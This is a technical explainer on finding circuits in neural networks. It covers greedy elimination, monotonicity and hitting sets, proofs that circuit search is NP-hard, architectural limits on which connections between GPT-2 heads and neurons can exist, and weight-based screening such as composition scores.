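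For the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the three versions compare as follows.

| Version | Guarantee | Tests for n components | Tests for n = 307,200 | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Ends at a quasi-minimal circuit | About log₂ n | 19 | 0.02 seconds |
| One pass | Reaches a quasi-minimal circuit along the way | n | 307,200 | 5 minutes |
| Repeated passes | Ends at a locally minimal circuit | Up to about n² | 9.4 × 10^10 | 3 years |

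(The n² figure is a round upper bound. The exact worst case is n(n + 1)/2, or 4.7 × 10^10 tests, which would take a year and a half.)

A quasi-minimal circuit found with nineteen tests could contain one essential neuron and 307,199 useless ones. Even three years of repeated passes would not guarantee a subset-minimal circuit, because the loop tests components one at a time and would miss two that can be removed safely only together.

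### Monotonicity

Greedy elimination becomes much more reliable when adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a condition called monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues prove that under this condition, a single pass always ends at a subset-minimal circuit.

Suppose the loop ends with a circuit that contains a smaller faithful circuit. Then some component is in the larger circuit but not the smaller one. When the loop tried removing that component, everything in the smaller circuit was still in place, so by monotonicity what remained was faithful. The loop would therefore have left the component out, which contradicts the assumption that the component is in the final circuit.

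The result still may not be the smallest circuit. Suppose a behaviour survives whenever the model keeps either component a, or both b and c. This condition is monotonic, but a loop that tests component a first will remove it and end with {b, c} rather than {a}.

The six-node network violates monotonicity because adding v2 to the faithful circuit {v1} makes it unfaithful. Combining the faithful circuits {v1} and {v2, v4} gives a circuit whose output is always 0.

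Real models seem to violate it as well, because some components work against the behaviour. In the ten-head experiment, Aghilar and colleagues found a setting in which adding Name Mover 9.6 lowered the logit difference by 1.21. In the 26-head experiment, 19 of the heads lowered it in at least one setting, though often very little. The two Negative Name Movers had the largest effects, lowering it by up to 2.02 and 1.53. If a circuit counts as faithful when its logit difference stays above some threshold, adding such a head can make a faithful circuit fail. The circuit can also fail if the test requires a close match to the full model, since it may lack the component that normally offsets the added head.

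Hadad and colleagues give conditions that guarantee monotonicity. The usual tests replace each removed component's value with one particular value, such as its average. Their test requires the circuit to match the model on every input in a region, even when the removed components are given any values they could have on inputs from that region or a larger one. Adding a component to the circuit fixes it at its value on the current input, which the test had already allowed. The larger circuit is therefore tested on a subset of the same cases, so it passes if the smaller one did.

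This argument also assumes that the model can reach any state made by mixing activations from different inputs. That is a strong assumption for a deep network, because activations in later layers depend on those in earlier ones.

### Blocking sets

Under monotonicity, a researcher can also search for circuits by looking for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal from the full model makes it unfaithful. A and B are each a blocking set alone in the AND case, but only the pair is a blocking set in the OR case.

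Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. Otherwise, removing some blocking set would leave the circuit intact, and by monotonicity the remaining model would still be faithful. Conversely, any group of components that contains a member of every blocking set is a faithful circuit. If it weren't, the components outside the group would form a blocking set that shares no members with it. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest group that contains a member of every blocking set, called a minimum hitting set.

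In the example with a, b and c, the blocking sets, whose removal breaks the behaviour, are {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}. Component a belongs to all of them, so {a} is the smallest circuit, which the greedy loop missed.

Hadad and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It tests each component, then every pair, then every triple, and records the sets whose removal breaks the model, called blocking sets. After each round, it computes the smallest group that contains at least one component from every blocking set found so far, and tests whether that group is faithful. If so, the group is the smallest circuit. If not, its size is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, because finding more blocking sets can't make the required group smaller. Computing this group, known as a minimum hitting set, is hard in general, but existing solvers handle many practical cases.

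The method works well when small blocking sets are enough to identify the circuit, but redundancy makes blocking sets large. To find the blocking set of three Name Movers and their eight backups, the search would have to reach groups of 11 heads, and GPT-2 small has about 9 × 10^15 such groups.

Hadad and colleagues ran their experiments on small vision models that recognise handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs, or process camera images from a taxiing aircraft. They used single neurons as components for the digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the rest, and looked for blocking sets of at most three components. Binary search was the fastest method but left larger circuits than the single pass. The hitting-set method was the slowest but came closest to the smallest possible size. Some circuits from the single pass matched the lower bound on size,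 so no smaller circuit could have passed the test.

Their tests rely on a verifier, a program that proves a property for every input in a region instead of checking samples. In a separate experiment on the digit model, one-pass circuits tested only on samples averaged 12.6 neurons and held up across the whole region of nearby inputs 19% of the time. Verified circuits always held up and were only slightly larger, at 15.8 neurons, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

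## Is finding the smallest circuit provably hard?

Finding the smallest circuit is provably hard in general, unless a long-standing conjecture in computer science is false. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved this for multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons and have no attention heads. They also studied many related problems, such as finding which neurons a researcher has to remove to change an output, and found that most are also hard.

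As with route planning, a huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard, and for some problems, even a greedy method always finds the best answer. Adolfi and colleagues give the example of the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of cables that links a group of towns. We can find it by repeatedly adding the cheapest cable that links two unconnected parts. Greedy elimination can fail to find the smallest circuit, so the question is whether a cleverer method could succeed.

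### What "hard" means

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with input size. A problem counts as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Repeated greedy passes run in polynomial time because they need about n² tests for n components, while trying every subset takes exponential time because each extra component doubles the number of subsets to test.

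Suppose we want to know whether a group of 100 people contains a clique of ten, meaning ten people who all know each other. There are 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of ten, but checking one set takes only 45 questions, one for each pair. This problem is in NP, the class of yes/no problems where, whenever the answer is yes, there is a solution that we can check in polynomial time.

The hardest problems in NP are the NP-complete ones. Every problem in NP translates into each of them in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The clique problem is NP-complete, as are many problems in scheduling, routing and logic. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproved, so "provably hard" means "hard if P ≠ NP". An NP-hard problem is at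 least as hard as every problem in NP, but may not be in NP itself.

### Turning a clique into a circuit

In the basic query that Adolfi and colleagues study, we are given a network, an input and a number u, and must decide whether some circuit of at most u neurons produces the same output as the network on that input. The output is 0 or 1, and removed neurons contribute nothing, as in zero ablation. This problem is in NP because we can check a proposed circuit by running it once.

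The proof that the circuit problem is NP-complete uses a reduction, which translates the clique problem into the circuit problem. The direction matters because if every clique problem can be rewritten as a circuit problem, a fast method for finding circuits would also find cliques quickly.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal all know each other, Cal also knows Dee, and Dee knows Eli. To test whether some three of these five people all know each other, the reduction builds a four-layer network in which every connection has weight 1.

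| Layer | Neurons | What each neuron computes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | Passes on the input, which is 1 |
| People | 5, one per person | Copies the input neuron |
| Pairs | 5, one for each pair who know each other | Adds the values of its two people and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0 |
| Output | 1 | Adds up the pairs and subtracts 2, then outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 if it isn't |

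A pair neuron is active only if both of its people are in the circuit. In the full network, all five pair neurons are active, so the total is 5 − 2 = 3 and the output is 1.

A circuit of at most eight neurons that also outputs 1 must include the input neuron, the output neuron and at least three active pair neurons, which leaves room for the neurons of at most three people. Three people make up three pairs only if they all know each other, so the circuit exists exactly when the group contains a clique of three. Here it consists of the neurons for Ana, Ben and Cal, their three pair neurons, and the input and output neurons. For a clique of ten, the limit would be 10 + 45 + 2 = 57 neurons.

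What this network does is trivial, since it only copies its input. All the difficulty is in choosing the neurons.

The network has no negative connections, so it is also monotonic, and greedy elimination always reaches a subset-minimal circuit. But a loop that tries to remove Ana first will succeed, because Ben–Cal, Cal–Dee and Dee–Eli are enough to keep the output at 1. It ends with nine neurons, none of which it can remove. Monotonicity therefore doesn't make the smallest circuit easy to find.

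### Given inputs or every possible input

Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit local if it must match the network on particular inputs, and global if it must match on every possible input. Most work on language models concerns local circuits, because researchers test them on a finite set of prompts.

Checking a local circuit means running it on those prompts, but checking a global one can be infeasible because it has to match the model on every possible input. A network with 50 binary inputs has about 10^15 possible inputs, which would take about 36,000 years to test at 1,000 a second. Problems that ask whether there is a solution that works in every case, as this one does, belong to Sigma-2, the next level above NP. An everyday example is writing a hospital rota that works whichever combination of staff falls ill. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a global circuit of bounded size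 is Sigma-2-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems at that level.

Because local circuit search is NP-complete, researchers can translate it efficiently into the satisfiability problem (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some setting of yes/no variables makes a logical formula true. SAT is also NP-complete, but programmers have spent decades building solvers that often work well in practice, and circuit researchers might be able to use them. No efficient translation into SAT is known for the global search.

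Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", where a circuit looks faithful on the test data but fails elsewhere. Most of the digit-recognition circuits that Hadad and colleagues tested only on samples fit that description, because they failed somewhere in the region around those samples. A simpler explanation for such failures is that a test on a sample doesn't cover other inputs, but the theorem also shows that, in general, no fast algorithm can close the gap.

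### Which queries are hard and which are easy

The table gives the status of the main queries and includes two more classes. coNP is like NP, except that a "no" is easy to check instead of a "yes", because one counterexample is enough. #P contains counting problems, such as how many cliques of ten a group contains.

| Query | Exact question | Given inputs | Every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Do at most u neurons produce the network's output by themselves? | NP-complete | Sigma-2-complete |
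| Ablation | Are there at most u neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping | Are there at most u neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | Are there at most u neurons that produce the output for input y when they take their values on y and the rest keep their values on x? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit | Are there at most u neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
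| Counting | How many sufficient circuits have at most u neurons? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Robustness | Does the output stay the same after removing any u or fewer neurons from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Subset-minimal circuit | Find a sufficient circuit, of any size, that contains no smaller one | Open | Open |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it | Polynomial time | Open |
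| Concept neurons | Are there at least k neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another? | Polynomial time | Open |

The patching query most closely matches how researchers test circuits in language models, with y as the original prompt and x as the corrupted one.

The proof for ablation shows why testing small groups may not help. It uses another clique network, in which each person's neuron has a suppressor neuron that keeps it at zero. The output changes only after the researcher removes the suppressors of, say, ten people who all know each other. Removing any nine neurons has no effect, so tests on smaller groups don't help identify which ten to remove.

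Adolfi and colleagues included the counting query because a heuristic (a method with no guarantee) is more likely to find a small circuit when many exist. Counting them is at least as hard as finding one.

Finding a subset-minimal circuit of any size is the only query in the table whose complexity is open even for given inputs. Greedy elimination finds such a circuit quickly in monotonic networks, so if the general problem is hard, the hardness must come from non-monotonic networks.

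### Shallow networks are hard too

An NP-complete problem can still be manageable if the exponential part of its running time depends only on a quantity that stays small. Suppose a host has to disinvite at most ten guests so that no two of the remaining guests are feuding. At least one member of each feuding pair has to go, so the host can pick a pair, try removing each member in turn, and repeat with the pairs that remain. This gives at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, whether there are 100 guests or 10,000. Such problems are called fixed-parameter tractable, meaning they can be solved in some function of the parameter (here, the limit on removals) multiplied by a fixed power of the input size.

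The clique problem doesn't seem to work this way. Going from 100 people to 1,000 raises the number of sets of ten from 1.7 × 10^13 to 2.6 × 10^23, and no known method avoids this kind of growth. Such problems are called W[1]-hard, and computer scientists believe that none of them are fixed-parameter tractable.

Circuit search is hard even in networks with only a few layers, assuming W[1]-hard problems are as hard as believed. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit remains W[1]-hard even when the depth of the network, the number of input and output neurons, the largest weight and bias, and the size of the circuit are all small at once. The clique network shows why. As the number of people grows, only the two middle layers get wider. The network still has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1.

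Because of this, restricting the search to a few layers doesn't make the smallest circuit easy to find. In the clique network, all the difficulty comes from the connections between two neighbouring hidden layers, so ruling out every other pair of layers would leave the problem as hard as before. Two layers of GPT-2 XL contain 12,800 neurons, which have 2^12,800 subsets. Restricting the search to two layers still saves a great deal of work for methods that test each neuron or connection once.

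The search is tractable when depth and width are both small, because the network then has few enough neurons for the researcher to try every subset. At 1,000 tests a second, this takes 17 minutes for 20 neurons, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40.

### Nearly smallest circuits

Some hard problems are easy to solve approximately. If the host repeatedly picks a feuding pair and disinvites both guests until no feuds remain, the number disinvited is at most twice the minimum.

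Adolfi and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts for circuits and found none. They list the smallest sufficient circuit as inapproximable in five senses. The first two are that no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or to get as close to the smallest as we like given more computing time. The other three cover algorithms that may occasionally fail, for example by giving a wrong answer in a few cases or with small probability. The proof for these three is only a sketch, and it relies on further conjectures about complexity.

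The proof for sufficient circuits does not rule out an algorithm that always finds a circuit within some constant factor, such as two, of the smallest size. The proofs for ablation, patching and necessary circuits are stronger because they rule out any such guarantee, even a factor of 100.

### Questions with fast answers

The main replacement Adolfi and colleagues propose for the smallest circuit is the quasi-minimal circuit, which binary search finds quickly. They adapt the same method to patching. The researcher chooses the order in which the search removes neurons, and can get a smaller circuit by using gradients to put the neurons that look least important first.

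Finding neurons that respond to a concept is easy because the researcher can judge each neuron separately. To find neurons that respond to Paris, for example, the researcher only has to run the model on one set of prompts about Paris and another about other cities, then keep the neurons whose activation is above a threshold on every prompt in the first set and below it on every prompt in the second. The problem stays easy if each neuron must also affect the output. But testing neurons separately doesn't show how they work together.

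Robustness is hard to check over a whole network but feasible within a small set of heads, because the number of subsets depends only on the set's size. The three Name Movers and eight Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit have 2,048 subsets, which take about two seconds to test at 1,000 a second. This would show exactly which combinations of heads can be removed without losing the behaviour. The researcher still has to know which heads to put in the set. A guarantee for every possible input also requires a small number of input neurons.

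### Earlier results from neuroscience

Neuroscientists, who can now switch chosen neurons on and off in living animals, face a similar problem. In fruit flies, silencing one pair of neurons eliminates certain feeding behaviours. Ramaswamy proved in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (2019) that the most extensive kinds of understanding can require a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, again unless P = NP. In a talk, Ramaswamy (2020) estimated that the number of experiments laboratories can perform typically grows more slowly than the number of neurons.

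*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) showed that several of these problems are harder still, including finding the smallest set of neurons that is enough for a behaviour. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes both NP and Sigma-2. The result holds even if every neuron has at most six connections.

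The extra difficulty in biological circuits comes from loops. Sharma and Srivastava prove that when a circuit feeds back into itself, even predicting whether a given neuron will ever fire is PSPACE-complete. A multilayer perceptron has no loops, and neither does a single run of a transformer, so they avoid this problem. They are quick to run, and the only hard part is choosing what to remove.

### How far the results reach

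These worst-case results show that no fast algorithm works for every network, but the networks in the proofs are wired to encode cliques, and training may never produce anything like them. Training is also hard in the worst case. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts Blum and Rivest's 1992 proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units can classify a set of examples correctly. People still routinely train far larger networks.

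The comparison isn't entirely reassuring. Someone training a network can measure its error and stop when it is low enough. Researchers can also measure a circuit's faithfulness, but they have no similar measure of how much smaller the circuit could be.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that a worst-case analysis is appropriate while so little is known about the circuits in real networks. They also argue that experience fits the theory, since existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or too large, and their performance varies a lot between tasks. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it can't be expected to solve the hard queries and is better suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. The failures of existing methods are weaker evidence of hardness than they may seem, because a method can also fail on an easy problem. For example, greedy elimination keeps five nodes instead of one in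 the six-node XOR network, although trying all 64 subsets would take a fraction of a second.

The theorems are also limited to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with single neurons as components. Adolfi and colleagues point out that transformers contain MLP blocks, so the results bear on neuron-level searches in language models. That seems right, since a method that worked for every transformer would also have to work when the MLP neurons are connected in ways that make the search hard. But the proofs don't cover circuits made of attention heads.

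The queries also require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly, while researchers usually accept an approximate match. This requirement is looser than it sounds because the output is only a 0 or a 1. In the example with five people, the total before the final step is 3 for the full network and 1 for the eight-neuron circuit, but both give the same output. Asking for the smallest circuit that keeps at least a third of the total would lead to the same clique problem. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a looser standard could help in other cases. They note that allowing continuous values makes some hard problems easy but leaves others hard.

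The best hope is that trained networks have some structure that makes small circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that redundancy could help, because a heuristic is more likely to find a circuit if many different ones produce the same behaviour. Redundancy would also make it harder to say which circuit explains the behaviour. They think the evidence so far is against such structure, but they recommend looking for it in the weights of trained networks, because an algorithm designed around it could have guarantees that are impossible for networks in general.

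## Which layer pairings and connections can be ruled out before testing?

A transformer's architecture rules out more than half of the conceivable connections between attention heads before any testing. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 20,592 ordered sender-receiver pairs, but only 9,504 of them run from an earlier layer to a later one. Researchers can skip the other pairs without missing any connections, because none exist in that direction.

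Any further exclusion depends on an assumption about what training has produced. A researcher might assume that only neighbouring layers interact, that components with poorly matched weights don't interact, or that the components of a circuit are active at the same time. If the assumption is wrong, the search will miss part of the circuit.

### What the architecture rules out

Four rules hold for any model of the GPT type.

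1. A later layer can't feed an earlier one.
2. Components that run in parallel can't feed each other. This covers the heads of one layer and the neurons of one MLP block.
3. A token can't influence the tokens before it.
4. Only attention moves information between token positions.

The first two rules account for the 11,088 missing head pairs. Of these, 9,504 run from a later layer to an earlier one, and 1,584 join heads in the same layer. The count of 32,491 connections for GPT-2 small already excludes such pairs.

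Whether attention heads can feed the neurons in their own layer depends on the model. In GPT-2 they can, because each layer's attention block runs before its MLP block. In the Pythia models, both blocks read the same input at the same time, so these connections can be ruled out. Pythia-160m therefore has 442,368 fewer possible connections from heads to neurons than GPT-2 small, although the two models have the same number of layers, heads and neurons.

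The third and fourth rules matter when a researcher counts components separately at each token. In the 14-token IOI prompt, a head can carry information along 105 of the 196 ordered pairs of positions. MLP blocks work on each position separately, so neurons are far more restricted. In a 100-token prompt, the third rule alone allows 5,050 combinations of positions for each pair of neurons, but the fourth leaves only the 100 in which both neurons are at the same token.

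The model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so the last layer's components at earlier positions can't affect the prediction and can also be ruled out. For the IOI prompt, this removes 169 of GPT-2 small's 2,184 components.

All of this applies only to direct connections. A neuron at one token can still affect a neuron at a later token if an attention head between them carries the information across. Any behaviour that depends on an earlier token therefore needs at least one attention head.

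### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, show how these rules narrow a search. If a text mentions "Dana Petrov" and later "Dana" again, with each name a single token, an induction head at the second "Dana" attends to the earlier "Petrov" and raises the score of "Petrov" as the next token.

To do this, the head has to find the token that came after the first "Dana". It compares a query from the second "Dana" with a key at every earlier position. But the vector at "Petrov" starts out with only the identity and position of "Petrov", so nothing in its key matches "Dana".

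A previous-token head supplies the missing information by attending from "Petrov" to the token before it, "Dana", and adding a record of "Dana" to the vector at "Petrov". An induction head can then match its query against that record. The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, because all the heads in a layer read the vector before any of them adds to it.

A researcher who finds an induction head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small can look for its previous-token head among the 60 heads of layers 0 to 4 and ignore the other 84. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Richard Wang, 2026; not the Wang who led the IOI paper) identified five induction heads in this model: two in layer 5, one in layer 6 and two in layer 7. Judging by the weights, the previous-token head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11) is the strongest source for the keys of all five.

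### Betting on nearby layers

The simplest assumption is that each layer communicates only with the next layer or the next few. Another is that the whole circuit lies in a few chosen layers. The architecture guarantees the second row of this table, but the last three rows are assumptions that may be wrong.

| Connections considered | Head pairs in GPT-2 small | Neuron pairs in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
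| Every ordered pair | 20,592 | 9.4 × 10^10 |
| Earlier layer to later layer | 9,504 | 4.6 × 10^10 |
| Up to three layers apart | 4,320 | 5.7 × 10^9 |
| Adjacent layers | 1,584 | 1.9 × 10^9 |
| Within four chosen layers | 864 | 2.5 × 10^8 |

A model with L layers has L(L − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, of which L − 1 are adjacent. Keeping only adjacent layers therefore divides the number of connections by L/2, which is 6 for GPT-2 small and 24 for GPT-2 XL. At 1,000 tests a second, testing each connection between neurons in GPT-2 XL once would take 22 days instead of a year and a half.

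Limiting the search to adjacent layers still leaves too many possible circuits to test them all. The 9,504 head pairs in GPT-2 small have 2^9,504 subsets, a number with 2,861 digits. The 1,584 adjacent pairs have 2^1,584 subsets, a number with 477 digits. Dividing the number of connections by a constant only divides the exponent by that constant.

The number of subsets of heads doesn't change at all, since every head is still a candidate. Dropping whole layers does reduce it, but even four layers have 48 heads and 2^48 subsets, which would take about 9,000 years to test at the same speed. (Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in shallow networks, so a few layers can be enough to cause trouble.)

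Searching only adjacent layers would miss many connections in the IOI circuit. It would exclude every connection from the Duplicate Token heads to the S-Inhibition heads, which are four to eight layers later. Of the 12 pairs between the four S-Inhibition heads and the three Name Movers, the search would keep only the four that run from layer 8 to layer 9. It would also exclude three of the five links from head 4.11 to the induction heads.

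A wider window avoids these losses but rules out far fewer head pairs. The longest of the IOI links runs from layer 0 to layer 8, so the window must span eight layers to include it. A window that wide keeps 8,640 of the 9,504 pairs, ruling out only 9%.

If a researcher rules out a connection that matters, the mistake is much easier to notice when they overwrite the excluded connections with values from a corrupted prompt. The circuit then fails to reproduce the behaviour and its faithfulness drops. If they instead leave the excluded connections running untested, the circuit can look faithful because the missing connection still contributes to the output.

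### How far apart are connected heads?

Whether nearby layers are a good bet depends on how far apart the components that communicate usually are. Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to estimate from the weights how well one component's output matches another's input, called the composition score. Let W be the matrix through which the earlier component writes to the residual stream, and R the matrix through which the later one reads from it. The score is

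C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

The score is 0 if the reader reads nothing that the writer adds. It is 1 only if the reader and writer each use a single direction and those directions are the same. A neuron reads along one direction and writes along another, so the score for two neurons is the absolute cosine similarity between the first neuron's output direction and the second neuron's input direction. If the weights pointed in random directions, the squared score, C², would average 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. This is 1/768 for GPT-2 small.

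Richard Wang calculated this score for every connection that the architecture allows in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, including connections that involve the initial encoding or the output. Scoring the 630 million connections in GPT-2 small took 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and scoring the 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B took 11 minutes. A researcher who screens by weights therefore doesn't need to exclude distant layers to save time.

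Wang counted a pair of heads in GPT-2 small as linked if its score was unusually high through the queries, keys or values of the receiving head. By this criterion, 717 of the 9,504 pairs were linked.

| Layers apart | Possible pairs | Linked pairs | Share linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,584 | 102 | 6.4% |
| 2–3 | 2,736 | 165 | 6.0% |
| 4–6 | 3,024 | 193 | 6.4% |
| 7–9 | 1,728 | 199 | 11.5% |
| 10–11 | 432 | 58 | 13.4% |

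By this count, searching only nearby layers works slightly worse than picking pairs at random. Adjacent layers make up 17% of the possible pairs but 14% of the linked ones, and layers at most three apart make up 45% of the possible pairs but 37% of the linked ones. The median link spans five layers.

However, Wang compared each pair only with other pairs of the same type at the same distance. A pair ten layers apart counts as linked if its score stands out among pairs ten layers apart, even if that score would be ordinary for pairs in neighbouring layers. The table therefore shows that exceptional pairs are more common at long range, not that distant heads are more strongly connected.

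The results are more favourable to a window when measured against random directions instead, at least in the middle of the model. Heads in layers 2 to 6 match heads in the next one to three layers much better than chance. Heads in layer 0, however, match those in layers 1 to 7 worse than chance, but they match those in layers 10 and 11 and the output well, so a window would remove the connections for which layer 0 seems best suited.

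Distance is also a poor reason to rule out connections from the initial encoding of the tokens. Heads and neurons in every layer read this encoding more strongly than chance would predict, and for neurons the match gets better with depth. The share of neurons that match it better than chance exceeds the share that match it worse by 8 percentage points in layer 0 and by 88 points in layer 11.

Limiting the search to a few layers does no better on this evidence. Wang used a standard community-detection algorithm to group the linked heads of GPT-2 small, and each of the five resulting groups spanned at least eight of the twelve layers.

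These scores describe which connections the weights permit. They don't show that the model uses a connection on any given input, so a long-range match may carry nothing important. The table also covers only one small model. The IOI links between distant layers come from the same model, but they are better evidence against a narrow window because Wang and colleagues tested them by patching.

### Skipping layers in Gemma 9B

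A search can also connect distant layers by using different components. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from the MATS research programme, used residual stream features from four sparse autoencoders placed about ten layers apart. Everything an earlier layer passes to a later one goes through the residual stream, so no information can bypass these checkpoints. The search can therefore be safely restricted to neighbouring checkpoints, whereas restricting it to neighbouring layers of heads could miss connections between distant layers.

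This makes it more feasible to search larger models. Marks and colleagues placed three autoencoders in every layer, which would mean training 240 for a model with 80 layers. The Gemma project used four autoencoders and a learned mask that selects features, and found circuits for subject–verb agreement, IOI and two tasks that involve predicting the output of Python code. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. The project used no error nodes, so whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct couldn't contribute to the circuit's performance.

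One code task was to look up a name in a Python dictionary and predict the stored number, or an error if the name was missing. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens, so the model treated a name that had appeared before as present. Those features respond to any repetition, so the researchers guessed that the model would wrongly predict a number if the names were the dictionary's values instead of its keys. Looking up "Ethan" in such a dictionary should produce an error, but the model gave 66% probability to a number and about 8% to the error message.

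So a circuit with large gaps between layers can still lead to a correct prediction about the model, but it doesn't show how the model gets from one checkpoint to the next. A commenter on the report objected that skipping layers "still feels unprincipled". In the extreme case, the commenter argued, a researcher could reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly with a single autoencoder on the final layer and learn next to nothing about how the model computes its answer. The researchers agreed that their circuits may miss how and when the model computes something, but argued that knowing which representations matter at each checkpoint is useful in itself.

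The objection matters whenever such a short circuit is treated as a full explanation. The method lists the features at each checkpoint but not the connections between them. Each checkpoint also has to hold everything that later layers need, so a name that the model carries unchanged from start to finish needs its own feature at all four checkpoints. This made the IOI circuit large and hard to interpret. The project didn't compare its four checkpoints with more closely spaced ones, so it is unknown how much the method misses between the four.

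### Screening by weights

A researcher can calculate the composition score for every pair of components and test only the pairs that score highly, instead of excluding whole layers. The calculation needs no prompts, and the same scores can be used for every behaviour.

The plain score is noisy. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried it on pairs of GPT-2 small heads already known to interact in the IOI circuit, and found that these pairs didn't reliably score higher than random ones.

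One likely reason is that the score averages over everything a head reads and writes. A head in GPT-2 small writes along 64 independent directions. Suppose two heads share one of these, the other 63 don't overlap at all, and all their directions are equally strong. Then C² is 1/64 × 1/64 = 1/4,096, less than a fifth of the 1/768 expected by chance. The heads would look unconnected by this measure, even though one can pass information to the other along the shared direction.

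Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix into its separate directions before scoring. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ,

where each term reads along one direction, writes along another, and has a strength s. They then calculated the composition score for one term at a time. In the example above, the shared term alone would have a C² of 1/64, or 12 times the chance level.

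The difference was just as clear on real heads. One of the 64 terms of S-Inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average when matched with Name Mover 9.9. Deleting the top-scoring term from an S-Inhibition head usually reduced the Name Mover's attention bias toward the correct name by 7 to 14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. Merullo and colleagues followed such terms from head to head and recovered almost the whole IOI circuit without running the model.

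They already knew from Wang and colleagues which heads to begin with, which made the search much easier. The refined score also did not reveal a comparably narrow channel between previous-token heads and induction heads, but Richard Wang recovered that link with the plain score, so neither version works for every kind of connection.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, took the opposite approach and ignored strength altogether. Their measure compares the 64-dimensional space that one head writes to with the 64-dimensional space that another reads from. It finds the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other, then the next smallest among directions at right angles to those already used, and so on. The projection kernel is

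PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄.

It ranges from 0, when the spaces don't overlap, to 64, when they are identical. Two random spaces of this size in GPT-2 small would average about 5.3.

In a small two-layer model, the kernel was high only for the two pairs that join a previous-token head to the main induction head. The composition score was high for just one of them and fairly high for many unrelated pairs. In GPT-2 small, the top 20 connections into queries included links from S-Inhibition head 8.10 to a Name Mover and two Backup Name Movers, and the top 20 into keys included links from previous-token heads to induction heads. The top 20 into values were much less informative, as only one linked two heads of known function.

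The two measures agree well across all pairs of heads, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3% of either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. A screen keeps only the highest-ranked pairs, so two researchers who choose different measures could test largely different connections.

Screening by weights can shorten the list of neuron connections to test. In GPT-2 small, Wang found 78,861 pairs of neurons with a cosine above 0.23, while random directions would be expected to produce 0.07. Testing only those pairs would cut the number of connections by a factor of about 7,900, compared with a factor of 6 from testing only adjacent layers. The best-matched pairs, with cosines of at least 0.5, also tend to be active together on ordinary text, with a median correlation of 0.31 against 0.03 for random pairs.

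A strict cutoff can still miss most of what neurons contribute. Wang ranked neurons by how well their outputs matched the inputs of the five induction heads, then replaced the top ones with their averages. He measured copying by showing the model a sequence of 128 random tokens twice and recording how much better it predicted the second copy. Replacing the top 100 neurons reduced this improvement by only 0.6%. Replacing the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of 1,000. The ranking had found relevant neurons, but their effect was spread over hundreds of them.

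Weights can also help find groups of heads that testing one head at a time would miss. One of the five groups in GPT-2 small contained all five induction heads and 25 others. Removing the whole group eliminated 94.7% of the copying improvement, while removing only the induction heads eliminated 60.8%. In GPT-2 medium, the figures were 93.4% and 4.7%. This looks like the redundancy that hides Backup Name Movers from single ablation. But the method doesn't always narrow the search much. In Pythia-2.8B, the corresponding group contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. In GPT-Neo-125M, removing random heads from the same layers did nearly as much damage as removing the group, so the test gave little evidence that the group was special.

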